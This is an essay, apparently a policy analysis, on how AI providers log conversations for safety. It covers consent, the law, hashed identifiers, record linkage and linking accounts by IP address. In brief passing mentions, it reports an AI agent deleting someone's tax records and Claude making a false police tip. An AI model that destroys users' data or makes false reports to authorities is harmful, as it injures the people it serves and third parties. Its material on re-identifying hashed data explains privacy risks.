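#### Would the people sought opt out?

Fraudsters would, and even if only one user in a thousand opted out, that small group could include most of them.

The premise applies much less to the other incidents in a safety log. The woman in Denver whose agent deleted her brother's tax records complained, and would presumably have let engineers study the record. Volunteers might provide enough data to find many such failures, but their data would not give reliable counts, because people who volunteer may use the system differently from people who don't. WHO cites this kind of selection bias as a reason for health registries to include every case.

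#### Does the harm fall on others?

The usual argument for logging AI use is that users have no right to put other people at risk. This applies when someone uses a model to defraud pensioners or plan a shooting, but not when a user asks about suicide, because he mainly endangers himself.

Public-health agencies also collect records about people who pose no danger to others. *Permitted Uses and Disclosures* (2016), a US government fact sheet, gives the example of a hospital that sends patients' records to a state cancer registry. Cancer isn't contagious, but the registry collects the records because complete figures help the state understand the disease and plan treatment. An AI provider could defend using self-harm conversations in the same way, to count them and check whether its model responded well. Sending the police to a user's home would need a separate argument about the danger to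 that person.

#### Is collection necessary and proportionate?

Some collection is necessary. For instance, only Anthropic could have spotted the distillation campaigns in its own traffic. But keeping every conversation needs its own justification, as does linking accounts.

Proportionality is harder to judge, because providers publish so little about what their monitoring achieves. Outsiders would need to know roughly how many serious harms a provider prevented, how many conversations its staff read, and how many of those turned out to be innocent. The last number could be large. More than a quarter of Grosse and Ebert's respondents had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to, in roughly equal numbers for entertainment, to explore its limits or to get specific information. A detector that flagged every such attempt would mostly catch curious people. About a quarter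 of those who used chatbots in their leisure time also said they never removed sensitive details from what they typed, so a reviewer who opened one of their conversations might read a great deal unrelated to safety.

Health agencies also reduce the burden by keeping their records away from the police. WHO advises against sharing identifiable surveillance data with agencies that are likely to act against the people in it. Police and security services should usually get access only with a compelling justification and after due legal process, partly because people who fear the police may avoid clinics or lie to staff. AI providers refer users to the police as part of their safety work, so the public-health comparison gives them the least support for the use of records that can hurt a user most. An imminent threat to somebody's life is probably a compelling justification. A general suspicion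 that a user is dangerous is a much weaker one, and OpenAI has moved toward it by making its criteria for referral more flexible since Tumbler Ridge.

#### Is the company accountable to the public?

Public duty is the weakest premise. A health department collects data under a statute that elected legislators can amend, and it usually has no product to sell. An AI company writes its own terms and decides what counts as misuse. OpenAI was entitled to challenge the British Columbia privacy commissioner's order in court, but the public still lacks the information.

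Companies also have their own interests. The earlier Anthropic policy listed both detecting misuse and marketing its products among the "legitimate interests" for which it used personal data. This shows why somebody outside the company should check how safety data is used, although a company may have several good reasons to hold data and the policy doesn't prove that Anthropic ever used safety data for marketing. WHO recommends independent and impartial oversight of surveillance, and treats a proposal to use surveillance data for commercial or security purposes as a change that may need ethical scrutiny.

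Private companies can take part in public-health surveillance. Under the HHS guidance, a "public health authority" can include a body acting under a contract with a health agency or a grant of authority from one. WHO worries that governments may lose access to the data when they outsource surveillance. The contractor's authority still comes from a public agency, however, and no agency has given an AI provider comparable authority over its users' conversations.

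A less familiar part of the same HIPAA exception is a better model. It lets a hospital give patient information to a company that makes a drug or medical device, so the company can collect reports of side effects, recall defective products or monitor safety after a product goes on sale. Like an AI provider, the company has a commercial interest in the product whose failures it investigates. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product, and the exception covers only purposes related to its quality, safety or effectiveness. This model fits cases where an agent deletes somebody's files much better than cases where a user plans a crime, because the company investigates its product rather than the patients who use it.

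#### The duty to act on what monitoring finds

WHO holds that once a state has surveillance data, it has a moral duty to use them to improve people's health. AI providers have claimed the right to look at how people use their systems, but they have not clearly accepted a duty to act on what they find. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, OpenAI has argued in its defence that it had no duty to warn anyone.

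Both positions may be correct in law. In the US, people generally have no duty to protect someone from another person's violence unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Chatbot providers are not psychotherapists, although some people use chatbots for therapy. A court that extended the duty to providers would also have to decide how identifiable the victims must have been to the provider.

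If victims could sue over every missed warning, a provider might report many harmless users to protect itself, or monitor less so that it had fewer warnings to miss. A narrow duty to act, limited to credible threats that staff have reviewed, would reduce both risks. Having no duty would weaken the argument for monitoring, because the provider justifies its access to everyone's conversations by the harm it can prevent, yet would remain free to do nothing when it found a threat.

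### How far statute fills the gap

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them to log events automatically. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to a national authority, normally within 15 days. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

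The delay matters less for chatbots, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's power to enforce this duty began a year later. The duty gives developers a legal reason to document serious incidents, and gives a public body the right to be told about them. It does not authorise developers to monitor everyone, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in force.

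California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a narrower set of events. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries that follow from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law ties that term to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which falls far below that threshold, or of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which injured nobody.

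For everyday safety logging in Europe, a provider is therefore likely to rely on the GDPR's legitimate-interests provision. It allows a company to process personal data without consent if the company needs the data for a legitimate interest and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Those people can object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A provider could reject a fraudster's objection on those grounds, but only after considering it.

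Legitimate interest works better as a legal basis for protecting the provider's own service than for policing. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice accepted that network security can be a legitimate interest if the company needs the data for it. But it held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its business. A law that requires the company to share the information could justify doing so. Meta also could not cite the protection of human life as a general, preventive reason for processing everyone's data. A provider that discovers a specific threat to somebody's life can probably still report it, but scanning every conversation mainly to find people to report would be much harder to defend.

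Conversations often reveal a person's health, sexuality or religion, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing such sensitive data. The provider also needs one of a short list of exceptions. One covers public health, but the provider can rely on it only if a law provides for the processing and includes suitable safeguards.

US lawmakers have partly dealt with a similar problem with child sexual abuse images. Online companies must report the images they find, but the federal statute does not require them to search. Each company therefore decides whether to search and how closely. If it searched on the government's orders, it might become the government's agent and face the constitutional limits on government searches. For product failures, an AI incident statute that followed the FDA model could go further by specifying what providers may collect and letting a regulator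 inspect the log. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does this for ordinary chatbot use.

### What a notice should contain when consent is not the basis

A provider that does not rely on consent still has to explain its logging. WHO says information about the nature, purpose and risks of surveillance should be public whether or not officials seek consent, and it lists eight matters that call for transparency. The table adapts them to a safety log.

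| What WHO wants made public | What an AI provider should disclose |
|---|---|
| Aims and duration | The harms it looks for, and the fact that monitoring is permanent |
| Reasons for the activity | Why it does not ask for consent, and the legal basis it relies on instead |
| Benefits and burdens | How many serious cases it finds; how many people it wrongly flags or bans |
| Scope and methods | Which data it collects; what software scans and what staff read; whether this includes temporary chats |
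| Uses, and who makes them | Whether flagged conversations train models; when it contacts the police |
| How someone monitors that use | Who checks which staff opened which records, and why |
| Oversight of later uses | Which people outside the company review a new use before it begins |
| Recourse | How to appeal to a person, and which regulator takes complaints |

The most important sentence belongs beside the training setting, where users will see it: "This setting does not turn off safety review, and you cannot turn safety review off." Similarly, FTC staff concluded from the ScanScout case that a company must disclose the limits of an opt-out clearly and conspicuously. If flagged conversations can still be used to train models, the company should say so on the same screen.

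A provider can publish the kinds of harm it looks for and the possible consequences, but withhold details that it worries would help people evade detection, such as the scores that trigger a review or the signals that link two accounts. Most of the information in the table would not help a fraudster.

Many of the people in a log will never see the provider's settings page. Someone who reaches the model through another company's app sees that company's notice, so the provider has to give the developer an accurate description of its logging to pass on. FTC staff recommended the same arrangement for tracking companies and the websites that use them. People whom users write about, like the boy in Leeds, may have no contact with either company. The provider cannot notify them individually without making the intrusion worse, but it can publish the notice where anyone can read it and accept complaints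 from people without accounts.

The rows on monitoring and oversight will be the hardest to complete. A provider can clearly describe its data and purposes in an afternoon, but if nobody outside the company can inspect the log, the provider has to disclose that in the notice too.

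## Choosing the identifiers to record

Someone who uses an AI model through another company's app appears in the provider's log under whatever code the app's developer sends. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks developers to send a safety identifier, such as a hashed email address, and says they can send a session code for visitors who haven't logged in. Anthropic asks for a similar identifier in its *API Safeguards Tools* and also advises hashing it.

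Both companies leave the choice to the developer, but OpenAI gives developers a strong incentive to send a separate identifier for each user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if OpenAI detects suspicious hacking-related activity in an app's traffic, it may temporarily cut off everyone who uses the app. If the developer sends separate identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

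That task needs only a code that stays the same for one user and differs from everyone else's. But a developer who follows the advice literally may send one that other people can work out from an email address.

### Why a hashed email address is not anonymous

As with the hashed email addresses that advertisers exchange, the same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically run the function backwards. In the FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), for example, the fictional phone number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130.

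Someone can match a hashed email address to its owner without reversing the hash. Suppose Maya uses a language-learning app whose developer hashes her address, maya@example.com, and sends the result to an AI provider with each request. Anyone who obtains the provider's log and has a marketing list of a million email addresses can hash every address on the list and look for the results in the log. The hashing takes an ordinary laptop a few seconds. If Maya is on the list, they can find her conversations. The hash is a pseudonym that hides her address only from people who don't already have it.

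The provider may have Maya's email address. OpenAI collects the email addresses of people with ChatGPT accounts, so if Maya has one, the company could hash her address and find out what she does in the language app. The hash does not prevent this, though OpenAI's policies might forbid it.

Some identifiers are easy to guess even without a list. Ed Felten, a former chief technologist at the FTC, pointed out in 2012 that a computer could hash possible US Social Security numbers until it found the right one, in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. FTC staff now put the time at seconds. Phone numbers and IP addresses have the same weakness, so a provider that hashes the IP addresses in its safety log does little to hide them.

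Hashing also lets companies join records about the same person. Suppose Maya also uses an app for people trying to stop drinking, and its developer hashes email addresses the same way. Both apps send the provider the same code, so the provider can link her language exercises to her conversations about alcohol without knowing her name. Advertisers use hashed email addresses to join records in the same way. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook the hashed addresses of users and visitors, knowing that Facebook would recover the originals. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used that information to target adverts.

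The same code can reach several AI companies. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes an app's requests to models from different providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, if one model fails and another takes over, the gateway sends the same code to whichever provider answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could therefore each hold the same code for Maya. A developer can avoid this by setting different values for OpenAI and Anthropic.

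### Who holds the key, and for how long

A keyed hash makes guessing much harder. The developer mixes a long secret string, the key, with the address before hashing the result. Without the key, somebody who has Maya's address can't test whether a code is hers.

Anyone who has the key can still recover hashed identifiers by hashing likely values and looking for matches. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* describes this risk for health organisations that share a key. If the key leaked, an attacker with one of their files could hash every date of birth in a 100-year period, only about 36,500 possibilities, or every name in a public dictionary.

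A developer also has to decide which apps share a key and when to change it. The table compares five options, assuming the developer keeps its keys secret.

| Code the developer sends | Who can link what | For how long | Safety task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of the email address | Anyone with the address can find the person's records; anyone with codes from two apps can join them | As long as the person keeps the address | None that the other codes allow, though a new address still defeats it |
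| Keyed hash, with one key for several apps | The provider can join those apps' records; only key holders can get from an address to a code | Until the key changes | Recognising the person in apps that don't have the key |
| Keyed hash, with a different key for each app | The provider can follow a user within one app; only that app's developer can say who it is | Until that app's key changes | Noticing that someone banned from one app is using another |
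| Keyed hash, with a new key each month | The provider can follow a user within one app for that month | A month at most | Seeing a threat develop over several months; making a ban last |
| Random session code | The provider can link the requests in one session | Until the session ends | Counting repeated violations; blocking a person |

A different key for each app is the best default. It lets the provider follow and block one user within an app, which is what OpenAI says it wants the identifier for. A plain hash also lets the provider follow people between apps, which this purpose doesn't require.

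A permanent random code works equally well within one app. The developer assigns it at sign-up and stores it with the account. Because the code is not computed from the user's email address, a leaked key cannot reveal the address, but a leaked copy of the developer's user table could.

One drawback of separate keys is that a person whom the provider blocks for asking how to make a biological weapon could continue in another app. If a case is serious enough, the two developers can agree on a temporary key. The first hashes the blocked user's address with it, the second does the same for its own users' addresses, and they compare the resulting codes. Afterwards they destroy the key and all the codes that didn't match. This links the blocked person's records without linking anyone else's.

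Monthly keys suit a provider that mainly wants to count users, but a ban would stop working when the key changed and the user got a new code. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. The developer can partly fix this by computing the banned user's new code each month and telling the provider to block it. The ban then stays in force, while everybody else's codes still expire.

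A provider can also use keyed codes for its own account holders. A small team holds the key and replaces the account numbers with codes before researchers open the log. The researchers can then follow a user's conversations over several weeks, but they must ask the key holders whose account it is, and the key holders can demand a reason and record it. This protects people less if they have identified themselves in what they wrote, which a later section covers.

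None of these codes is much use against a dishonest developer, because the provider sees only the code and can't easily check that it represents one user. The resellers in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic could have sent a new identifier with every request, or the same one for a thousand customers.

### One account, several people

Even an honest developer's identifier usually represents an account, which several people may share. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of AI assistants that companies built around a single user but that came to involve other people. Families talk to these assistants together, and friends plan trips with them. An assistant may also treat a bystander's words as an instruction from its owner.

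If a father and his daughter share an account, the safety identifier attributes both her questions about self-harm and his questions about pesticides to him. A better hash won't separate the two users. The provider could try to tell them apart by writing style or time of day, but that would mean building a probabilistic device graph inside the account, with the errors that involves. It would do better to label the field "account" rather than "person" and make sure reviewers know the difference. If an app already has separate profiles for family members, the developer can send a different identifier for each.

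### How health researchers match people without sharing names

Recognising a repeated email address is fairly easy, but finding the patients that two hospitals have in common is harder because names and addresses contain typing errors and nicknames. Ordinary hashes match only if the inputs are identical. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* gives an example in which the hash of "John" begins with 8C17A3 and the hash of "Jon" with 861A42, so comparing the hashes doesn't show that the names differ by only one letter.

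Privacy-preserving record linkage methods find records of the same person in different databases without revealing who the person is. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher, 2009) introduced a popular version, which has five steps.

Each hospital cleans its records by putting the fields into a standard form, for instance by removing spaces and converting names to lower case. Software for an Australian infection-surveillance network also uses a national list of nicknames to match Bill with William. Nguyen, Stoové and colleagues tested this software in *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage of Deidentified Records Within a Public Health Surveillance System* (2020).

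Each name can be split into fragments, usually pairs of neighbouring letters, with a blank at each end of the name. SMITH gives _S, SM, MI, IT, TH and H_. SMYTH gives _S, SM, MY, YT, TH and H_. The names share four of their six pairs.

Each hospital encodes the fragments in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions convert each fragment into positions in the row, and the hospital sets the bits at those positions to 1. Schnell and colleagues illustrate this with 30 bits and two hash functions. The pair _S sets bits 1 and 5 in both names' filters, while YT sets bits 2 and 3 only in the filter for SMYTH. In practice, both hospitals use keyed hash functions with the same secret key, so that outsiders can't encode a list of names and compare the results with the filters.

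The Dice coefficient measures how much two filters overlap. It equals 2*h*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of bits set to 1 in each filter and *h* is the number of positions set to 1 in both. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical filters.

| | SMITH | SMYTH | Shared | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 × 4 / (6 + 6) = 0.67 |
| Bits set to 1 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 × 8 / (11 + 10) = 0.76 |

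The encoded score is a little too high because different letter pairs sometimes set the same bit. Without these collisions, six pairs and two hash functions would set 12 bits in each filter, and the score would be 0.67. Real systems use filters of several hundred bits or more, which makes collisions rarer.

**Combining the evidence.** A similar surname is weak evidence that two records match, so the software also compares first names, birth dates and other fields. For each field it uses two probabilities: *m*, the chance that the field agrees if the records describe the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees if they describe different people. Agreement usually adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. Suppose birth dates agree in 95% of pairs that describe the same person and in one in 30,000 pairs that don't. A matching birth date then adds about 15 points. If sex agrees in 98% of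 same-person pairs and half of the others, a match adds only about 1 point. The software links pairs whose total score exceeds a cutoff.

The hospitals send their filters, labelled with random record numbers, to a separate matching organisation that doesn't have the key. If a hospital did the matching, it could use the key to guess the names in the other's filters. The hospitals send the medical data to the researchers, with the same random numbers but no names. The matching organisation tells the researchers which numbers belong together, without seeing the medical data itself. This arrangement fails if the matching organisation colludes with one of the hospitals.

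### How accurate the matching is

*A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters* (Randall, Wichmann and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on about 5.6 million hospital records and 68,955 death records from Western Australia. One team encoded the records, and another linked them without seeing the names or knowing the correct matches. For 99.3% of the deaths, the encoded linkage found exactly the same hospital records as a conventional linkage with readable names.

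That figure measures agreement between two methods, which can both be wrong about the same person. Where they disagreed, the conventional linkage usually did better. It found additional hospital records for 432 deaths, compared with 48 for the encoded linkage, and most of the additional links on both sides were right. A mistake in setting up which pairs to compare, not the encoding, caused about two-thirds of the 432. But Randall and colleagues warn that such mistakes are harder to notice when nobody can read the names. The encoded linkage's few confirmed false links included twins, a pair of siblings, and two unrelated people with similar names and birth dates who lived in the same hostel.

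Matching that tolerates spelling differences finds more true links but also makes more false ones. *Evaluation of approximate comparison methods on Bloom filters for probabilistic linkage* reports a test on 4.3 million emergency-department records from New South Wales. Exact matching missed 233,405 links and made 29,040 false ones. Using the Dice coefficient to compare Bloom filters reduced the missed links to 170,801 but raised the false ones to 34,876.

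The choice of cutoff can matter even more. In *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) looked for patients shared by two neighbouring hospital systems in Los Angeles. They used a commercial product that hashes combinations of fields instead of building Bloom filters. Its strictest setting gave 100% precision but only 31% recall, while its loosest gave 98.7% precision and 97% recall. The recall figures are probably somewhat high, because Bell and colleagues could count only the patients that at least one of two matching systems had found.

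The product did well partly because it used Social Security numbers. The hospitals had kept these numbers out of their ordinary matching system for privacy reasons, but were comfortable using them in hashed form. Hashing can therefore lead organisations to use more sensitive identifiers than they otherwise would, which is a risk if the key leaks.

Missing data also reduces accuracy. In the larger of Nguyen and colleagues' two tests, with 86,538 records, the software found 94% to 95% of true links under most settings. It found 66% when two combinations of fields had to agree, because many records lacked the Medicare number that most combinations used. An AI account often contains an email address, a payment card and perhaps an unverified name, so a provider should expect results closer to 66%, or worse.

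### How attackers can break the encoding

A Bloom filter must preserve resemblances between names to be useful for matching. Attackers can exploit the same property, sometimes without the key. Common letter pairs repeatedly set the same bits, so the matching organisation can compare how often each bit is set with how often each pair occurs in real names. Schnell and colleagues recognised this weakness when they proposed the method.

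A graph-matching attack uses whole records. The attacker takes a list of named people, such as a phone book, and builds a graph that connects similar names. They then build a second graph from the encoded records and look for the same patterns of connections. For example, SMITH connects to several similar names, while an unusual name may connect to none.

Researchers have repeatedly strengthened the encoding, and others have broken the stronger versions. *Breaking BAD?* (2026) describes an attack that identified up to 91.6% of the records in a version meant to resist earlier attacks. It also proposes a replacement that withstands all known attacks, though earlier replacements also looked safe at first. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) compared four encodings and found that the ordinary Bloom filter gave the least privacy.

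These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. The 2025 comparison assumed that the attacker had a readable copy of the same dataset. *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage* (Heng, Armknecht and colleagues, 2022) varied how many people appeared in both the attacker's list and the encoded one. The attack worked well only when the two lists contained nearly the same people, and its success fell sharply as the overlap shrank. A Bloom filter is therefore reasonable protection for data that goes to a trusted matching organisation under contract, but not for a file that might become public.

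### Comparing banned users between AI companies

Suppose one AI company has banned 10,000 people for serious misuse, and a second company wants to know whether any of them have accounts with it. Both could send encoded identifiers to a separate matching organisation, which would tell the second company which of its accounts matched. Neither company would have to show the other its customer list, and the second would learn nothing about banned people who weren't its customers.

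The companies wouldn't need Bloom filters for most of the useful identifiers. An email address, phone number or payment card either matches or doesn't, so a keyed hash is enough. It also hides the similarities between people's records that a graph-matching attack relies on. The main danger is that the key leaks, because phone and card numbers are easy to guess and an attacker with the key could check each guess against the hashes.

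Bloom filters would help if the companies also wanted to compare names, but comparing names would be much riskier. If the second company has 100 million users, the comparison involves a trillion pairs. Even if only one pair in a billion matched by mistake, the companies would get 1,000 false matches, perhaps more than the number of banned people who have accounts with the second company. The second company would also have to encode its entire customer list, which might overlap heavily with a list an attacker could buy. I would use names only to check accounts that already match on a stronger identifier.

 

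Health departments already do something similar for HIV. People diagnosed in one US state often receive care in another, so both states may count the same person. Departments upload their case records to the ATra Black Box, a locked server developed by Georgetown University. It compares names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, reports the matches and erases the data. *Using the ATra Black Box to Improve Public Health Data Linkages* (Rhodes, Jaurretche and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 state and local health departments had enrolled by 2024. In an early trial with three departments, more than 95% of the matches in the "exact" and "high" confidence categories were correct. Because the server works with readable names, the data is protected by locking the server and erasing the records, rather than by an encoding that somebody could later break.

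AI companies could copy the locked server, or use keyed hashes with a separate matching organisation, for a short list of people banned for serious misuse. Either method would catch people who reuse a phone number or payment card, but would miss a banned user who gets a new email address and card. Patients rarely have a reason to hide from the matching software, so the accuracy of health linkages is weak evidence of how many determined evaders a company would find.

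Hiding the names of people who don't match wouldn't protect those who do, either. The second company learns whose account matched and that another company banned that person. If the ban was a mistake, or punished something the second company allows, the match extends the harm to the second company's service, and to the whole family if they share the account. The companies would at least have to agree on which offences justify inclusion and send the reason with each match. A later section considers what they should do before blocking anyone.

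A company could also misuse the system to look people up. It could add a journalist's phone number to its customer list and learn from the result whether a competitor had banned her. Designers of these linkage systems commonly assume that participants follow the procedure, even if they are curious about the data. That assumption may not hold for commercial rivals, so the matching organisation would need to limit the number of comparisons and audit where the entries came from.

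Finally, a successful match creates demand for more data. *Cross-Jurisdictional Data Exchange Impact on the Estimation of the HIV Population* reports that after the HIV trial, the three health departments wanted more variables and more regular exchanges, and began to share data outside the Black Box as well. They had legal authority and good medical reasons to do so. An AI company that learns a customer is on a competitor's ban list will want to see the conversations behind the ban. No method of encoding identifiers can settle whether it should see them.

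## Linking accounts that share an internet address

A banned user who returns with a new email address and payment card may still be on the same home Wi-Fi. An AI provider sees the internet address behind every request, so it can look for accounts that share one. Advertising companies have linked phones and browsers this way for years. Malloy and colleagues published an algorithm for it that is short enough to work through by hand. Malloy, Barford and colleagues (2017) had already used it in *Internet Device Graphs* to sort 1.2 billion US devices into 100 million groups meant to represent households.

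### How the algorithm works

The input is a list of records, each with an identifier, an IP address and a time. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Divide the time into periods. For each address in each period, count the different identifiers that appeared there, and call this number *N*.
2. If *N* is above a chosen limit, ignore that address for that period.
3. Otherwise, add 1/*N* to the weight of every pair of identifiers that appeared there.
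4. Add up each pair's weight over all addresses and periods.
5. Keep the pairs whose total weight is above a cutoff, γ (gamma), and discard the rest.
6. Run a clustering algorithm on the pairs that remain.

Dividing by *N* gives a link more weight when fewer identifiers share the address. Two phones that share an address with one other device are probably related, but two phones among forty devices may not be.

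For the last step, Malloy and colleagues used the Louvain method, which moves identifiers between neighbouring groups to improve the grouping. Louvain can then merge the groups into larger ones, but the team used only the result of the first pass, before any merging.

A higher cutoff, γ, gives smaller groups. Malloy and colleagues write at one point that a small γ gives groups that correspond to one person, but they must mean a large γ, because they then say that decreasing it produces households.

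A high cutoff also misses some real links. At γ = 0.8, the setting used for households, the number of identifiers in the graph fell from 1.17 billion to 696 million because the other 40% had no link strong enough to keep. Some of those identifiers probably belonged to people who used a single device alone, but others must have had a real match that the algorithm missed.

### An example with AI accounts

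Suppose an AI provider runs the algorithm on six weeks of its log. It counts accounts instead of cookies, treats each day as one period, ignores any address that more than 100 accounts used that day, and sets γ to 0.8.

| Who shares the address | Accounts there each day | Days together | Weight of each pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people at home in the evening | 3 | 10 | 10/3 = 3.3 | Linked, correctly, as a household |
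| Two strangers in a busy café | 40 | 5 | 5/40 = 0.125 | Not linked |
| Eight colleagues in a small office | 8 | 20 | 20/8 = 2.5 | Linked, wrongly, as a household |
| Residents of a hostel | 25 | 30 | 30/25 = 1.2 | Linked, wrongly, as a household |
| Customers of a mobile carrier | 2,000 | 42 | None, because 2,000 is over the limit | Not linked |

The café isn't a problem, because the algorithm would link the two strangers only after they had been there together on 33 days. The office is harder to handle. Raising γ to 3 would separate the colleagues and keep the family linked, but it would also split up a family whose members were online together on only eight evenings (8/3 = 2.7). No cutoff can reliably distinguish a small office from a home, since the weight measures only how often people share a connection and with how many others. The time of day would help, but the algorithm doesn't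 use it.

If one of the colleagues also belongs to the family, clustering makes things worse. Her account has seven links to office accounts, with a total weight of 17.5, and two to family accounts, with a total weight of 6.7, so Louvain would probably put her in the office group. The provider would then treat eight people who don't live together as a household, and leave her out of the household where she does live.

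The reassuring result in the mobile carrier's row depends on how many of the customers behind the address use the provider, because *N* counts accounts, not people. If only five of the 2,000 customers do, the address looks like a family home, and two strangers who both appear on ten days get a weight of 10/5 = 2. Comscore, whose data Malloy and colleagues used, is less affected because it measures traffic across a large part of the internet. The problem would be worse for a small AI company than for a large one.

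The length of a period also affects which accounts are linked. With hourly periods, two people who spend three hours in the café on five days share 15 periods. If ten accounts are online there in a typical hour, the pair's weight is 15/10 = 1.5, which is above the cutoff of 0.8, so the algorithm links them. A provider that copied the cutoff but used a different period length would get a very different graph.

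Even the correct link in the table doesn't show what a provider usually wants to know, because the three accounts at home belong to three people. An advertiser selling garden furniture may be happy to reach any of them, but a provider that bans one of them wants to know whether that person has another account. The link instead leads to the other two people's accounts.

The algorithm also cannot catch the most obvious kind of returning user, someone who is banned and opens a new account a week later. It adds weight only when two identifiers appear at an address in the same period, and a closed account makes no more requests. To link the two accounts, the provider would have to compare the new account with addresses that the banned one used in the past. That is a reasonable change, but it makes the result depend on whether the same people still have the address.

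### What the 2020 study tested

Malloy and colleagues checked their household groups against a panel of volunteers who had let Comscore install special Wi-Fi routers. The routers recorded the devices that connected, which gave the true membership of more than 5,000 households. The panel did not include devices that connected on only one or two days, because these probably belonged to guests.

The test matched each real household with the group that shared the most identifiers with it. Precision was the share of that group's identifiers that belonged to the household, and recall was the share of the household's identifiers that were in the group. If a household had five identifiers and the best group contained three of them plus a neighbour's phone, precision would be 75% and recall 60%.

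The groups matched real households best in the week of 12 to 19 April 2020, when stay-at-home orders made links between households rarest. The method therefore does worse in ordinary weeks, when people also connect from work and cafés.

The test cannot show how many of the graph's other groups are offices or hostels, which matters for a safety log. It starts from real homes and looks for the group that fits each one, so a graph could do well on all 5,000 households and still contain millions of groups wrongly labelled as households.

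Malloy and colleagues proposed using the graph to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19 and delivering the warnings as adverts. Contact-tracing apps needed a large part of the population to install them, whereas advertising companies already had the data for the graph. The researchers hoped that the graph's scale would make up for it giving more false positives than GPS or Bluetooth.

The worked example shows why a larger graph does not solve the problem. Contact tracers want to find the two strangers in the café, since families can warn each other. With the cutoff γ at 0.8, the algorithm discards the pair of strangers. Lowering γ to 0.1 would link them, but it would also link every other pair of people who were there on the same five days, even if they came at different hours. A larger graph contains more such pairs.

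The data was convenient, but using it this way was an ethical problem because nobody in the graph had agreed to it. Malloy and colleagues note that the identifiers conform to "established privacy guidelines", and they planned to publish anonymised versions of the graph. They end their paper by asking whether the advertising industry's data could help against COVID-19 "in a privacy safe manner", and they leave the question open.

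### How often vendors' links are wrong

Television advertising gives the best recent evidence on how well IP addresses work in commercial use. An advertiser that wants to reach homes with young children, for example, may buy a list of those homes' IP addresses and show its adverts on internet-connected televisions there. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) reports a test of such lists from six large data vendors. The lists contained 938 million different pairs of IP address and home, and 5.6 billion pairs of IP address and email address.

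Truthset, which checks the quality of marketing data, got its truth data from two internet providers and a television distributor. These companies know which customers have which IP addresses, and each supplied a random sample of its subscribers for December 2024 to February 2025.

On average, the links to homes were right 13% of the time, ranging from 4% for the worst vendor to 18% for the best. Links to email addresses were right 16% of the time, ranging from 7% to 30%. The vendors agreed on only 6.4% of the links to homes.

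According to AdExchanger's *IP Address Match Rates Are a Joke*, Truthset used the truth data and machine learning to estimate how likely each link was to be right, from clues such as how recent the link was and how many sources had it. The 13% is an average of those estimates, because Truthset did not look up all 938 million pairs. Truthset calls its results preliminary, though it got consistent answers when it used each source of truth data separately.

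#### Why so many links fail

Many of the links were probably right when they were made. Internet providers often reassign addresses, so the address in an advertiser's file may now belong to a neighbour, as PPC Land's *FreeWheel warns IP-based ad targeting can miss 87% of households* explains. Links also become outdated when people move house. Vendors have little reason to delete old links, because their customers pay for the number of matches and rarely check them.

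Old links accumulate in the vendors' data, which listed an average of 3.2 IP addresses for each home, while the internet providers' records showed 1.2. Truthset found 11 addresses for one home in California over about four months, and nine of them were wrong. Seven of the 11 came from the same range, which suggests that someone in the home regularly used another network, perhaps at work. If so, the vendors made the same mistake that the algorithm makes with the eight colleagues.

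Old links are hard to filter out because vendors date them differently. One vendor's timestamp may show when it first saw the link, another's when it last saw it, and another's when it compiled the file. A buyer who asks for links from the past month may therefore get older ones.

Some links are wrong from the start. Vendors may guess a home's location from its IP address, but this usually identifies only the city. People who use a VPN, a service that sends their traffic through its own servers, appear at the VPN's address instead of their own. Vendors also miss many addresses from IPv6, the newer addressing system. About 54% of US internet users can connect by IPv6, but only 15% of the addresses in the vendors' files were IPv6.

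A later study by Adstra, which sells identity data, and the media agency InterMedia also found that links based on IP addresses don't last. PPC Land (2026) reports that 57% of IP addresses were consistent from one month to the next, compared with 71% of the identifiers built into televisions.

#### How far to trust the 13%

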